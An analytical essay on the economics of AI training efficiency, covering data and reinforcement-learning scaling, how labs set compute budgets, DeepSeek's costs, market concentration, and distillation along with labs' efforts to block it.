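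Data may be the most important source of savings that favours small runs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested how much it contributes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public text dataset. They then trained models with combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data were worth 12.0-fold in compute, compared with only 3.7-fold for six years of better model recipes.

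Much of the gain came from selecting text more carefully. The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection started from a much larger share of the web, which a trained classifier filtered for the text that would help a model most.

Patel and Han describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a model effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. Measured in compute, however, the gains clearly overlap. Independent gains of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold would multiply to 44-fold, but together they produced about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. The separate gains also overstated the total in the removal experiments on Transformers.

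These models were tiny. The largest would cost about $10 to train at 10^18 FLOP per dollar, and Grok 4 used 50 million times as much compute. Patel and Han expect the balance to change with scale. A small model can store little, so it benefits a lot from carefully selected text, while a large one can learn from mediocre text without losing much. Strict selection also leaves less text, so a large run would have to repeat it many times. Many improvements to model recipes keep very large runs stable, which matters little in a $10 run.

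Some evidence supports this. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which found that filtering helps at small amounts of compute but that, with enough compute, not filtering at all is best. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites another comparison, which found that most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. That is much less than 12-fold, but the collections and tests were different, so the contrast is only suggestive.

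Better data could also produce larger savings in larger training runs. In theory, choosing the right examples can make loss fall exponentially with the amount of data, much faster than a power law. None of these experiments covers synthetic data or text that labs buy from experts, which may now matter more than selecting web pages.

### Reinforcement learning and its ceilings

Researchers have only begun to measure how reinforcement learning scales. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used over 400,000 hours of computation on graphics chips to compare methods, mostly on mathematics problems. They fitted the share of problems solved, p, to an S-shaped curve:

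p(C) = p0 + (A − p0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, p0 is the starting score, A is the ceiling, and C_mid is the compute at which a model has made half of its possible gain. B sets how steeply the curve rises. Near the ceiling, the gap between the score and A is approximately (A − p0) · (C_mid/C)^B, so B plays the same role there as the scaling exponent does for loss.

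The formula separates three kinds of improvement. Halving C_mid is a uniform gain, which lets every developer reach the same score as before with half the compute. Raising B gives a larger gain on larger runs. Raising A makes scores possible that the old method could never reach, so the compute-equivalent gain for those scores is infinite.

Khatri and colleagues found that using more precise numbers in the model's final layer raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61, and that a different formula for the training loss also raised it considerably. Keeping the chips from sitting idle, changing the order of the problems and rescaling the rewards mostly helped models approach the same ceiling sooner. Some methods that looked better in short runs were worse in long ones, so a developer that has only enough compute for short runs might reasonably choose a different method from a frontier lab.

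The ceiling also depends on the model. Khatri and colleagues found a substantially higher ceiling for a larger mixture-of-experts model than for their main 8-billion-parameter model. Forethought adds that reinforcement learning needs some early successes to reward, so it may barely work on a model too weak to produce them. Both points suggest the gains from reinforcement learning are larger for developers that can afford larger models, but nobody has yet measured how its compute-equivalent gain changes with scale.

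The ceilings are uncertain. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, show that an S-shaped curve, which levels off, and a straight line in log compute, which doesn't, can each approximate part of the same training process. The fitted curves predicted later results better for some training data and tests than for others. The paper also finds that training often raised a model's score on a single attempt while lowering the share of problems it could solve at least once in 1,024 attempts. A method can therefore raise the ceiling on one measure while lowering it on another.

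## Whether labs spend the savings on larger runs

The comparisons so far took each developer's budget as given, but cheaper training can change how much a lab chooses to spend. A lab could train the model it had already planned and keep the savings, or train a bigger one. If labs kept the savings, developers with small budgets would catch up sooner.

### How much a lab should spend

Let V(C) be the value to a lab, in dollars, of a model trained with effective compute C. The lab chooses its spending S to maximise

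V(E × S) − S

At the best budget, the last dollar adds exactly one dollar of value, so E · V′(C) = 1. Multiplying both sides by S gives

S = C · V′(C)

The right-hand side is the slope of value against the natural logarithm of compute, so the lab should spend an amount equal to that slope. For example, if every tenfold increase in compute adds $2.3 billion of value, the slope is $1 billion at every scale, and the lab should spend $1 billion whether training is cheap or expensive.

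The convexity test for capability also applies to value. When efficiency rises, the lab should spend more if value is convex in log compute and less if it is concave.

If value grows as a power of compute, C^θ with θ between 0 and 1, the best budget is proportional to E^(θ/(1−θ)), and effective compute is proportional to E^(1/(1−θ)). The table shows the effect of making training ten times cheaper. Its last row assumes that value rises toward a ceiling in proportion to the fall in reducible loss, using the exponent of 0.155 from the meek-models paper.

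| How value depends on compute | Change in spending | Change in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| C^0.5 | 10-fold rise | 100-fold rise |
| C^0.25 | 2.2-fold rise | 22-fold rise |
| Linear in log C | None | 10-fold rise |
| Approaches a ceiling as loss falls | 27% fall | 7.3-fold rise |

Value has diminishing returns in every row, and yet in the first row a lab that saves 90% on training should respond by spending ten times as much. (If θ were 1 or more, returns wouldn't diminish at all, and the lab would spend everything it could raise.)

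Spending can also rise and then fall as training gets cheaper. Suppose a perfect model would be worth $4 billion, and the fraction of that value a lab achieves with compute C follows the S-shaped curve C ÷ (C + M). M is the compute needed to achieve half the value. If M costs more than $4 billion, the lab should spend nothing. As the cost of M falls from $2 billion to $1 billion, the best budget rises from $830 million to a peak of $1 billion. It then falls to $530 million when M costs $100 million and $190 million when M costs $10 million. Someone who saw only the rise would conclude that cheaper training always increases spending.

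Nobody knows how the value of AI grows with compute. One guess is that value is proportional to the length of task a model can finish, which Whitfill and colleagues found to grow as about C^0.45, where C is compute. If efficiency grows 3.9-fold a year, as in the meek-models paper, spending should then grow 3.1-fold a year, close to the 3.5-fold growth in frontier training costs. But if efficiency grows 15-fold a year, as Epoch AI's best guesses imply, spending should grow ninefold a year, so the close match may be a coincidence.

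### DeepSeek and the price of Nvidia's shares

In January 2025, many investors seemed to expect cheaper training to reduce spending. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17% after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January.

V3 was cheap to train compared with similar models. Its final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, according to Josephson, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million on the more powerful H100. DeepSeek put the cost at about $6 million. It reduced computation by using a mixture-of-experts design and less precise numbers, and reduced memory use by compressing the model's record of text it had already processed.

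R1 was cheap for a different reason. It added a stage of reinforcement learning to V3, and in early 2025 all developers were spending little on that stage. As Amodei explained in his essay on DeepSeek, a developer could still get huge gains by spending $1 million instead of $100,000. Several companies could therefore make a good reasoning model if they started from a strong model. He expected this to end as reinforcement learning budgets rose to hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

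Some commentators concluded from the low cost of training DeepSeek-V3 that labs would need fewer chips. Amodei first disputed the premise, judging V3's cost to be on trend at best. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's comparable model, was 7 to 10 months older and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, not billions. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. V3 was also somewhat worse than the leading American models, by perhaps a factor of two in compute, so a cost eight times lower than theirs would have been normal.

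The $6 million figure also excluded the cost of research, failed runs and the chips themselves. Amodei cited reports, which he couldn't confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, worth about $1 billion. If those reports are right, DeepSeek was not a small developer, and V3 is weak evidence of what a small developer could do.

Amodei's main reply was that labs put their savings into smarter models. He had an interest in the argument, since he runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was defending export controls on chips, but it can be judged on its merits. His essay claims both that efficiency gains cause companies to spend more and that labs train smarter models "for the same huge cost we were originally planning to spend". The spending model predicts the second outcome, constant spending, if value is linear in log compute. Amodei's own example is linear, since each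 tenfold increase in spending solves another 20% of coding tasks. For spending to rise, the value of a model must grow faster than the share of tasks it solves. That could well be true, since he thinks a tenfold increase in spending may separate an undergraduate's skill from a PhD's.

He also writes that only a company's financial resources limit its spending. A lab that already spends all it can raise won't respond to cheaper training as the formula predicts. Its budget will change only if investors become more or less willing to fund it.

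### Barnett on the Jevons paradox and the history of computers

Others, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded to the fall in Nvidia's shares by citing the Jevons paradox, which is that people sometimes use more of a resource in total when they learn to use it more efficiently. Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI agreed that spending would probably rise but thought the paradox was a poor argument for that view. Most studies of modern energy markets find that better efficiency reduces total energy use, because the extra demand offsets only part of the saving. The effect also varies by market. More efficient use of water has often increased consumption, while more efficient cars have mostly saved fuel.

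Barnett argues that the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI and everything else people buy, which measures how readily people replace one with the other as prices change. As AI gets cheaper, its share of total spending rises if the elasticity is above one and falls if it is below one.

As computation got cheaper, US spending on computers first rose and then fell as a share of GDP. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that the inflation-adjusted cost of computation fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose from a negligible share of US GDP in 1959 to about 1% in 2000. The share declined after the dot-com crash, even though computation kept getting cheaper, and was about 0.6% when Barnett wrote. Barnett suggests saturation as one reason, since a second mobile phone adds little for someone who can use only one at a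 time.

Spending on compute for AI had risen more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved rapidly. Barnett gives two reasons why better algorithms might lead to more spending. The first is the performance effect, which makes large runs more attractive. He notes that V3's main innovations should also work at very large scales, unlike distillation, which mostly helps developers match what others have already achieved. The second is substitution. As AI gets cheaper and better, firms buy it in place of other inputs, especially human labour.

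His long-run case depends mostly on the second reason. If AI remains just a better chatbot, nearly everyone will eventually have one that is good enough, and further savings will reduce spending, as happened with computers. If AI can do most human work, the market is far larger. Wages and other pay make up about 60% of American GDP, so compute spending could rise about 100-fold before it matched them.

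Spending rose in Barnett's data while algorithms improved, so better algorithms don't always reduce spending. But they may not have caused the increase, because investors might have paid for larger runs anyway once earlier ones had worked. The 100-fold figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. If competition pushed the price of AI labour down to a tenth of a worker's wage, firms would have to buy ten times as much work to spend the same amount. Barnett's argument also covers all AI compute, including the chips used to serve customers, so spending could rise as he predicts without larger training runs.

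### Budgets since DeepSeek

Labs have spent far more since January 2025, on both development and serving customers. The clearest evidence is the prospectus for Anthropic's planned stock market listing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) uses the prospectus to estimate that the company spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, up from at least $1.20 billion a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of its compute that served customers fell from at most 44% to at most 27%.

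OpenAI's research and development spending rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, according to leaked documents described in Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) cites a report that the company will burn another $40 billion in cash in 2027. These budgets pay for many experiments as well as the final training runs, but they are hard to reconcile with the prediction that labs would do the same work for less.

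Planned spending is even larger. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion in the next 12 months, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. Most of the agreements run for years and are hard to cancel. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the year's capital spending by the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion and called falling costs alongside rising spending a "Classic Jevons Paradox". As Barnett complained, the label describes the outcome without explaining it.

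Market growth is another possible explanation, besides cheaper training. Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while its spending on development compute rose about fivefold. In the power-law version of the spending model, a lab spends a constant share, θ, of the value it gets. By the Tom's Hardware estimates, Anthropic's spending on development compute fell from slightly more than its revenue to about 36% of it. The falling share could mean the value of larger runs is levelling off. But Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its budget for early 2026 probably reflected what it expected in late 2024 or early 2025.

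Money doesn't seem to be what limits Anthropic at present. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses the company as a case study and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the company still had about $131 billion in June after raising $141 billion in total. According to the prospectus, customers want more compute than the company has. Such a lab can't buy as many chips as it wants, so an efficiency gain may raise its effective compute without changing its spending much in the short run.

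### What buyers pay for

Labs' spending ultimately depends on whether customers will pay for better models. Some of the best evidence comes from Ramp, a company that manages business spending and can see what its American customers buy. Its lead economist, Ara Kharazian, argued in August 2026 that these customers were reaching a limit.

Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* found that in the first month of Anthropic's Fable 5, the model accounted for only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of what they spent there. Fable 5 cost roughly $10 per million tokens, twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for 25% of the tokens that businesses bought from OpenAI. Kharazian considered Fable 5 the best model on the market but concluded that the extra performance wasn't worth the price.

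A month later, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reported that the average price businesses paid had fallen 41% since March, from $1.15 to $0.68 per million tokens. Frontier models' share of tokens had dropped from a peak of 53% in August to 45%, but was still higher than at the start of July. Some companies had made cheaper models the default for their staff. In an interview with Fortune (2026), Kharazian called the trend a crack in the case for AI investment.

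Big Technology reported the fall from 53% to 45% as a shift in dollars, but Ramp's figures were for tokens, and frontier tokens cost more. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that frontier models took 67.7% of spending in September and 69.5% in October. Businesses use cheaper models for much of their work, but about two-thirds of their model spending still goes to frontier models.

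Big Technology gives a better example, Meta's personal assistant Muse. The Big Technology author expected Muse to fail because it didn't use a frontier model, but found that it worked quite well. Meta's Muse Spark model costs $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra. Muse shows that a cheaper model can be good enough for such a product, but it had fewer than a million daily users at the time, so it is little evidence of how much of the market wants one.

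Total spending is the more worrying figure for the labs. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* found that spending on tokens barely grew in August and September, even though businesses used more of them. In October, the average price fell another 21%, while spending on tokens rose 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic, so the number of tokens must have grown by more than a quarter, just enough to offset the lower price. Buyers would behave this way if value were linear in log compute. But Ramp's average price also falls when customers switch to cheaper models, so it doesn't cleanly measure how they respond to a price cut.

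A few months of data from one company's customers can't settle the question. In Ramp's data, the top 1% of businesses account for about 80% of the spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, and engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. Anthropic's total revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The slowdown among Ramp's customers therefore seems either to have been atypical or to have come too late in the quarter to show in Anthropic's revenue.

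### Rivalry and market concentration

A lab with competitors may have to spend its savings on larger runs even if better models won't increase customers' total spending. The economist John Sutton's theory of endogenous sunk costs, set out in a 1991 book, explains how this could limit an industry to a few firms.

A sunk cost is one that a firm can't recover if it leaves the market. If every firm needs the same factory, firms can't choose the size of that cost, and a larger market has room for more of them. But in some industries, firms choose how much to sink into research or advertising to make their products more attractive. A better product earns more in a larger market, so the leading firms spend more as the market grows. This raises the cost of competing, and the number of firms may never grow much.

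A simple contest, which is not Sutton's own model, illustrates the idea. Suppose N labs compete for total revenue W, and each lab's share is proportional to its effective compute raised to the power r. A larger r means that customers respond more strongly to a better model. If all the labs are alike, each will spend

S = r · W · (N − 1) ÷ N²

Training efficiency doesn't appear in the formula. If training becomes ten times cheaper for everyone, each lab still spends the same amount and trains with ten times the effective compute, and market shares don't change. A lab that kept the savings would lose customers to labs that reinvested theirs.

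If r is above 1, at most r ÷ (r − 1) labs can operate without losses, however large the market grows. With r = 1.5, the limit is three. If r = 1 and each lab also has some other fixed cost, the number of labs grows with the square root of revenue, so a market four times as large supports twice as many. Sutton's result therefore holds only if customers respond strongly to quality.

This differs from the usual argument that AI will be concentrated because training is expensive. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), for example, treats training as a large fixed cost and finds a strong tendency towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve most cheaply. If the cost were fixed, cheaper training and a growing market would both let in more competitors. In Sutton's theory they might not, because the leading firms would raise the standard that competitors must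 meet.

Several facts about AI fit the theory. Labs' research budgets have grown with the market, and so has the cost of training the most advanced models. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve its own AI. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) likewise describes a market in which firms lose value quickly when they stop innovating, and derives concentration from the technology itself. New competitors can still enter, but the recent example, SpaceXAI, had plenty of money. Kharazian credits it with an immense advantage in compute, and it was selling to 6.3% of Ramp's businesses by October, up from 4% in July.

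The argument is weakest on how customers respond to quality. AI as Normal Technology's *Up the Stack* describes models as relatively interchangeable and easy to switch between, which seems at odds with fears of monopoly. *Concentrating Intelligence* finds fierce competition among the leading labs today but predicts that economies of scale will bring more concentration later. Easy switching can support either outcome, because it lets the best model win customers quickly, which makes r larger, but also lets customers leave for a cheaper model once several are good enough. Fable 5's slow start suggests that, at least for many business tasks, a better model doesn't win a large share of the market at twice the price.

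If more customers made that choice, a lab could profit from staying a step behind the leaders, and the pressure to reinvest every saving would weaken. But so far the big labs have kept most of these customers. The cheaper models that gained in Ramp's September data were mainly OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet series. Only 6.4% of the businesses that paid for AI used platforms that offer open-weight models. Those platforms also sell closed models, so the share using open-weight models was probably lower.

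## Which savings reach small developers

The comparisons so far have mostly assumed that every developer benefits when training gets cheaper. But some savings apply to only part of the cost of making a model, and others come from methods that a lab keeps to itself. Developers behind the frontier can also save by training on the outputs of a stronger model.

### The final run and everything before it

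The training costs in earlier sections mostly cover the final training run, which produces the model a developer releases. Before that run, the developer has to pay researchers, collect or generate data, test ideas in smaller runs, and train some models it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how three companies divided their research and development compute. The dollar figures in the last two columns are calculated from its percentages.

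| Company | Period | R&D compute | Final training runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $480 million (9.6%) | $4.5 billion |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | $27 million (12.3%) | $189 million |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | $32 million (22.6%) | $109 million |

MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) are Chinese developers that disclosed their compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. OpenAI's total is less certain because Epoch AI took it from press reports about investor documents, which included projections for the last quarter of the year. The cost of OpenAI's final runs is also a rough estimate. GPT-4.5, probably the most expensive, may have used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Its cost would then be between $130 million and $1.2 billion, or at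 most about a quarter of the $5 billion.

MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models, whose training compute is especially hard to estimate. All three percentages are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computation, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

Anthropic's prospectus, as Tom's Hardware describes it, doesn't separate training costs from research costs, so its more recent figures don't show whether the pattern still holds at the frontier.

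DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure for V3 also left out earlier research and experiments, as the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* notes. If V3's final run made up the same share of R&D compute as at the other three companies, the full compute bill was between $25 million and $58 million, before salaries.

If the final training run became ten times cheaper and nothing else changed, R&D compute bills would fall by only 9% at OpenAI, 11% at Z.ai and 20% at MiniMax. Most savings also reach the experiments, because cheaper chips make every run cheaper and many better algorithms work at small scale. The exceptions are methods that help only in very large runs, since most experiments are much smaller.

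The cost of experiments can also widen the gap between developers. If every developer had to spend $10 million on experiments before training a good model, one with $20 million would have $10 million left for its final run, and one with $200 million would have $190 million. A tenfold difference in budget would become a 19-fold difference in spending on the final run. Cheaper final runs would leave that ratio at 19, but cutting the cost of experiments to $1 million would reduce it to about 10.5. Small developers would therefore gain most from cheaper experiments, or from not having to do them.

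Richer labs choose to run far more experiments, so in practice experiments aren't a fixed cost. By the estimates in the table, OpenAI spent 15 times as much as MiniMax on final training runs but about 41 times as much on everything else. If those experiments work, they should give OpenAI methods its competitors don't have.

### What a lab's own methods are worth

The best attempt to measure this advantage is *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, by Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson of MIT. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and fitted this equation to their scores on MMLU-Pro:

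ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 · log10(C) + period + developer + model

Here y is the score, corrected for random guessing, and C is training compute. The period term measures progress that all developers share. The developer term measures how much better one company's models do than their compute and release date would predict, and the model term is whatever remains.

A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79, so an increase of x in any other term is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(x/0.79). The period term rose by 0.69 between the first and last parts of the sample, and 10^(0.69/0.79) is about 7.5. Matching the later models with the earlier methods would therefore have taken about 7.5 times the compute.

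That estimate is uncertain. The period term was already as high for models from late 2023 to mid-2024, so the data show no shared progress after that. Among the 122 models from major developers, the same calculation gives only about 2.2-fold progress, which is statistically indistinguishable from none.

The differences between companies look larger. Compared with a group of small developers, DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently, while Microsoft and Nvidia used it about 61 times as efficiently. By this estimate, all ten major developers were more efficient than the small ones. But for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the standard error is nearly as large as the estimate, so the study doesn't establish that those three labs have a secret advantage. The developer term also includes the use of stronger "teacher" models, so a company may look efficient partly because it distils well. Among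 models from the same developer, efficiency at the 90th percentile was 41 times that at the 10th.

At the frontier, compute matters much more than any of this. Mertens and his co-authors attribute 80–90% of the best models' performance to it. The top score rose from 30% for Llama 2 70B in 2023 to 85% for GPT-4.5 in 2025, a gain of 2.5 on the equation's scale. The increase in compute alone predicts a gain of 2.9, but GPT-4.5 did worse than its size would suggest.

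This result depends on an outside estimate that GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10^27 FLOP to train. That is eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, the largest run it lists, so it is probably too high. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, frontier compute grew at most about 630-fold over the period instead of 5,000-fold. With the same slope, the predicted gain from compute would be 2.2, which is still most of the improvement. The researchers also found that scale was still the dominant factor when they dropped the models whose compute estimates came from that source.

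### Why efficiency matters more below the frontier

The savings are very different for a developer with a modest target. The first model in the data to reach a corrected score of 15% was Google's Flan-UL2, which took about 10^23.1 FLOP. By the end of the period covered, Nvidia's Minitron 4B reached that score with 10^21.4 FLOP, 50 times less. Shared progress and company methods contributed about equally to this reduction. If small developers' models are included, the reduction is close to 8,000-fold.

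Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down one of its own larger models and training the result on that model's outputs, so the 50-fold figure almost certainly leaves out the training of the larger model. The 8,000-fold figure follows only the most efficient model at each date. Because these models vary so much, the most efficient one may be very different from what a typical small developer can make.

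Still, efficiency should matter more below the frontier, because a developer that wants to reach a fixed score can turn every improvement in method into a smaller run. A frontier lab applies many of the same improvements to the largest run it can afford, so an outsider with equally good methods would still lack the compute to match it. Experiments are also much cheaper below the frontier. At the price of 10^18 FLOP per dollar used earlier, a run the size of Minitron 4B's costs about $2,500, so a developer can repeat it many times with different settings, which nobody can do with a $500 million run.

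Some of the efficiency gains below the frontier are proprietary, so small developers get those only if they can copy them.

The study has important limitations. Its data end in March 2025, it relies mainly on one test, and it excludes reasoning models because the training figures don't include their extra computation. A second test, of difficult mathematics, gave similar results, including an 11-fold shared gain. When the researchers added ten early reasoning models to the analysis, frontier progress depended somewhat less on scale. Reasoning models have become far more important since then.

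### Inventing and copying

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether a lab with a tenth of the frontier's compute could make up the difference by using it better. A gap that large is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The essay considers three routes: inventing better methods, copying other labs' methods, and training on other labs' models. Each closes the gap only if it helps the smaller lab more than the frontier labs.

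Small labs may invent their own savings because scarcity forces them to be efficient. They can also risk trying an unusual design, whereas a failed attempt on a frontier-sized run would be ruinous. DeepSeek, for instance, developed V3's memory compression and a cheaper form of reinforcement learning, and both were influential.

But testing ideas takes compute, and some of the best ideas only prove useful in large runs. Larger labs can also hire more of the best researchers. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. Epoch AI concludes that labs with more compute probably have an advantage in invention. That seems right for now, though a single breakthrough at a small lab could change it.

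Copying looks more promising, because a lab that is behind can avoid the leader's dead ends. Based on OpenAI's 2024 figures, a developer that knew in advance exactly what would work could skip about 90% of the R&D compute, enough to offset a budget roughly ten times smaller. But it would still have to pay for the final runs, and OpenAI's final runs cost more than three times MiniMax's entire R&D compute budget.

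Real followers also save much less than that. For every dollar of final training, MiniMax spent another $3.40 on R&D compute and Z.ai spent $7.10, compared with OpenAI's $9.40. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, and MiniMax fits that prediction better than Z.ai does. With three companies and wide margins of error, this is weak evidence either way.

In some cases, developers have followed a leading model within months, apparently using less compute. A small academic team built a rival to AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with perhaps half the training compute. The rival scored 80% on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. DeepSeek-R1 followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months and may have used a tenth of the compute, although the figure for o1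 is little more than a guess.

Epoch AI nevertheless doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold gap. A follower that learned every detail of a new model on its release day would still need perhaps three months to train its own version, while the leader kept improving. Frontier labs also get ideas from others by reading academic papers, studying open-weight models and hiring researchers from smaller labs. A small lab that publishes its best method therefore gives up most of its advantage, and a larger lab can use the method in a larger run.

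Followers gain more from copying than the leading lab does, because the leader has less to learn from them. But since the leader copies too, copying helps a follower stay a certain distance behind more than it helps the follower overtake.

### Training on a stronger model's outputs

Distillation is the method that most clearly favours smaller developers. In the original technique, a "student" model learns from the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to every possible next token, but an AI company's customers usually see only the finished text. Toner (2026) explained in testimony to the US Senate that, for today's language models, distillation often just means training on that text.

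DeepSeek, for example, used R1 to train several sizes of Qwen 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The table gives the resulting models' scores on two mathematics tests, AIME and the easier MATH, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
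| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The students were smaller than the table suggests, because R1 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters in total.

DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens, for this training. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so one pass through the examples takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP for the 32-billion-parameter model, which costs less than $1,000 at the price used above. That excludes the larger costs of making R1 and of Alibaba's original training of the Qwen models, which a small developer doesn't have to pay because others already have.

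The amount of compute that distillation saves depends heavily on the test. The 7-billion-parameter student came within five points of R1 on MATH but fell 22 points short on GPQA. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cuts the pretraining compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA and by several orders of magnitude on MATH. The larger saving on MATH is weak evidence about general ability, because a developer can choose training examples that suit a particular test.

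Distillation probably gives a several-fold saving across a broad range of abilities. Olmo 3, an open model, beat other open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one of its techniques, so sixfold is an upper limit on the saving from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models also appear to have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. Human judges preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models are noticeably worse at recalling facts. The essay's rough conclusion is that distillation narrows a tenfold gap but doesn't close it.

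A smaller student also retains less of what its teacher can do, and according to the essay, a student a hundred times smaller probably couldn't keep the same broad abilities. If the frontier lab keeps training larger models while a fixed-budget developer's grow more slowly, the student will eventually be too small to learn much from the newest teacher. Distillation doesn't replace reinforcement learning, since a model that must work in many different settings still has to learn from its own mistakes.

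A student model may also have no access to the best teacher. Unlike the use of a published algorithm, distillation is something the frontier lab can try to stop.

### The attempt to close off distillation

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported large-scale attempts to distil their models. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If MiniMax's exchanges averaged 10,000 tokens, as one analyst suggested, MiniMax alone could have gathered 100 billion tokens, about 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to train the Qwen models. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence called the resulting gains "meaningful" and "substantial", according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but Anthropic couldn't say precisely how large they were.

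Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes further campaigns by seven Chinese developers, with higher exchange counts. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July and more than 23 million to Moonshot. Some of these exchanges served other purposes, such as checking or cleaning training data, so the counts don't translate directly into savings. Alibaba, the heaviest user, is also one of the largest companies in China, so small developers aren't the only ones using this shortcut.

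These are accusations by a company about its competitors, and Moonshot credits the improvements in its Kimi K3 model to a new architecture. Distillation itself is common and legal. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents found that it had spread from research into ordinary industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times, November).

The US government has mostly responded with warnings. In April, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported a White House memo on the subject, and in July the Treasury secretary threatened sanctions. On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the country's cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies by name. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports the agencies' argument that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure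 also excludes the cost of data obtained through distillation. A Chinese embassy spokesman rejected the allegations. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any of the developers on its trade blacklist over distillation.

The labs' own defences may matter more. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes a copied exchange less useful for training. Anthropic has also made it harder for new customers to change the earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to expose the hidden reasoning. It can also require suspicious users to prove their identity. The surest defence is not to sell a model at all, but a lab that withholds its best model gives up revenue from it. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which the general public can't use.

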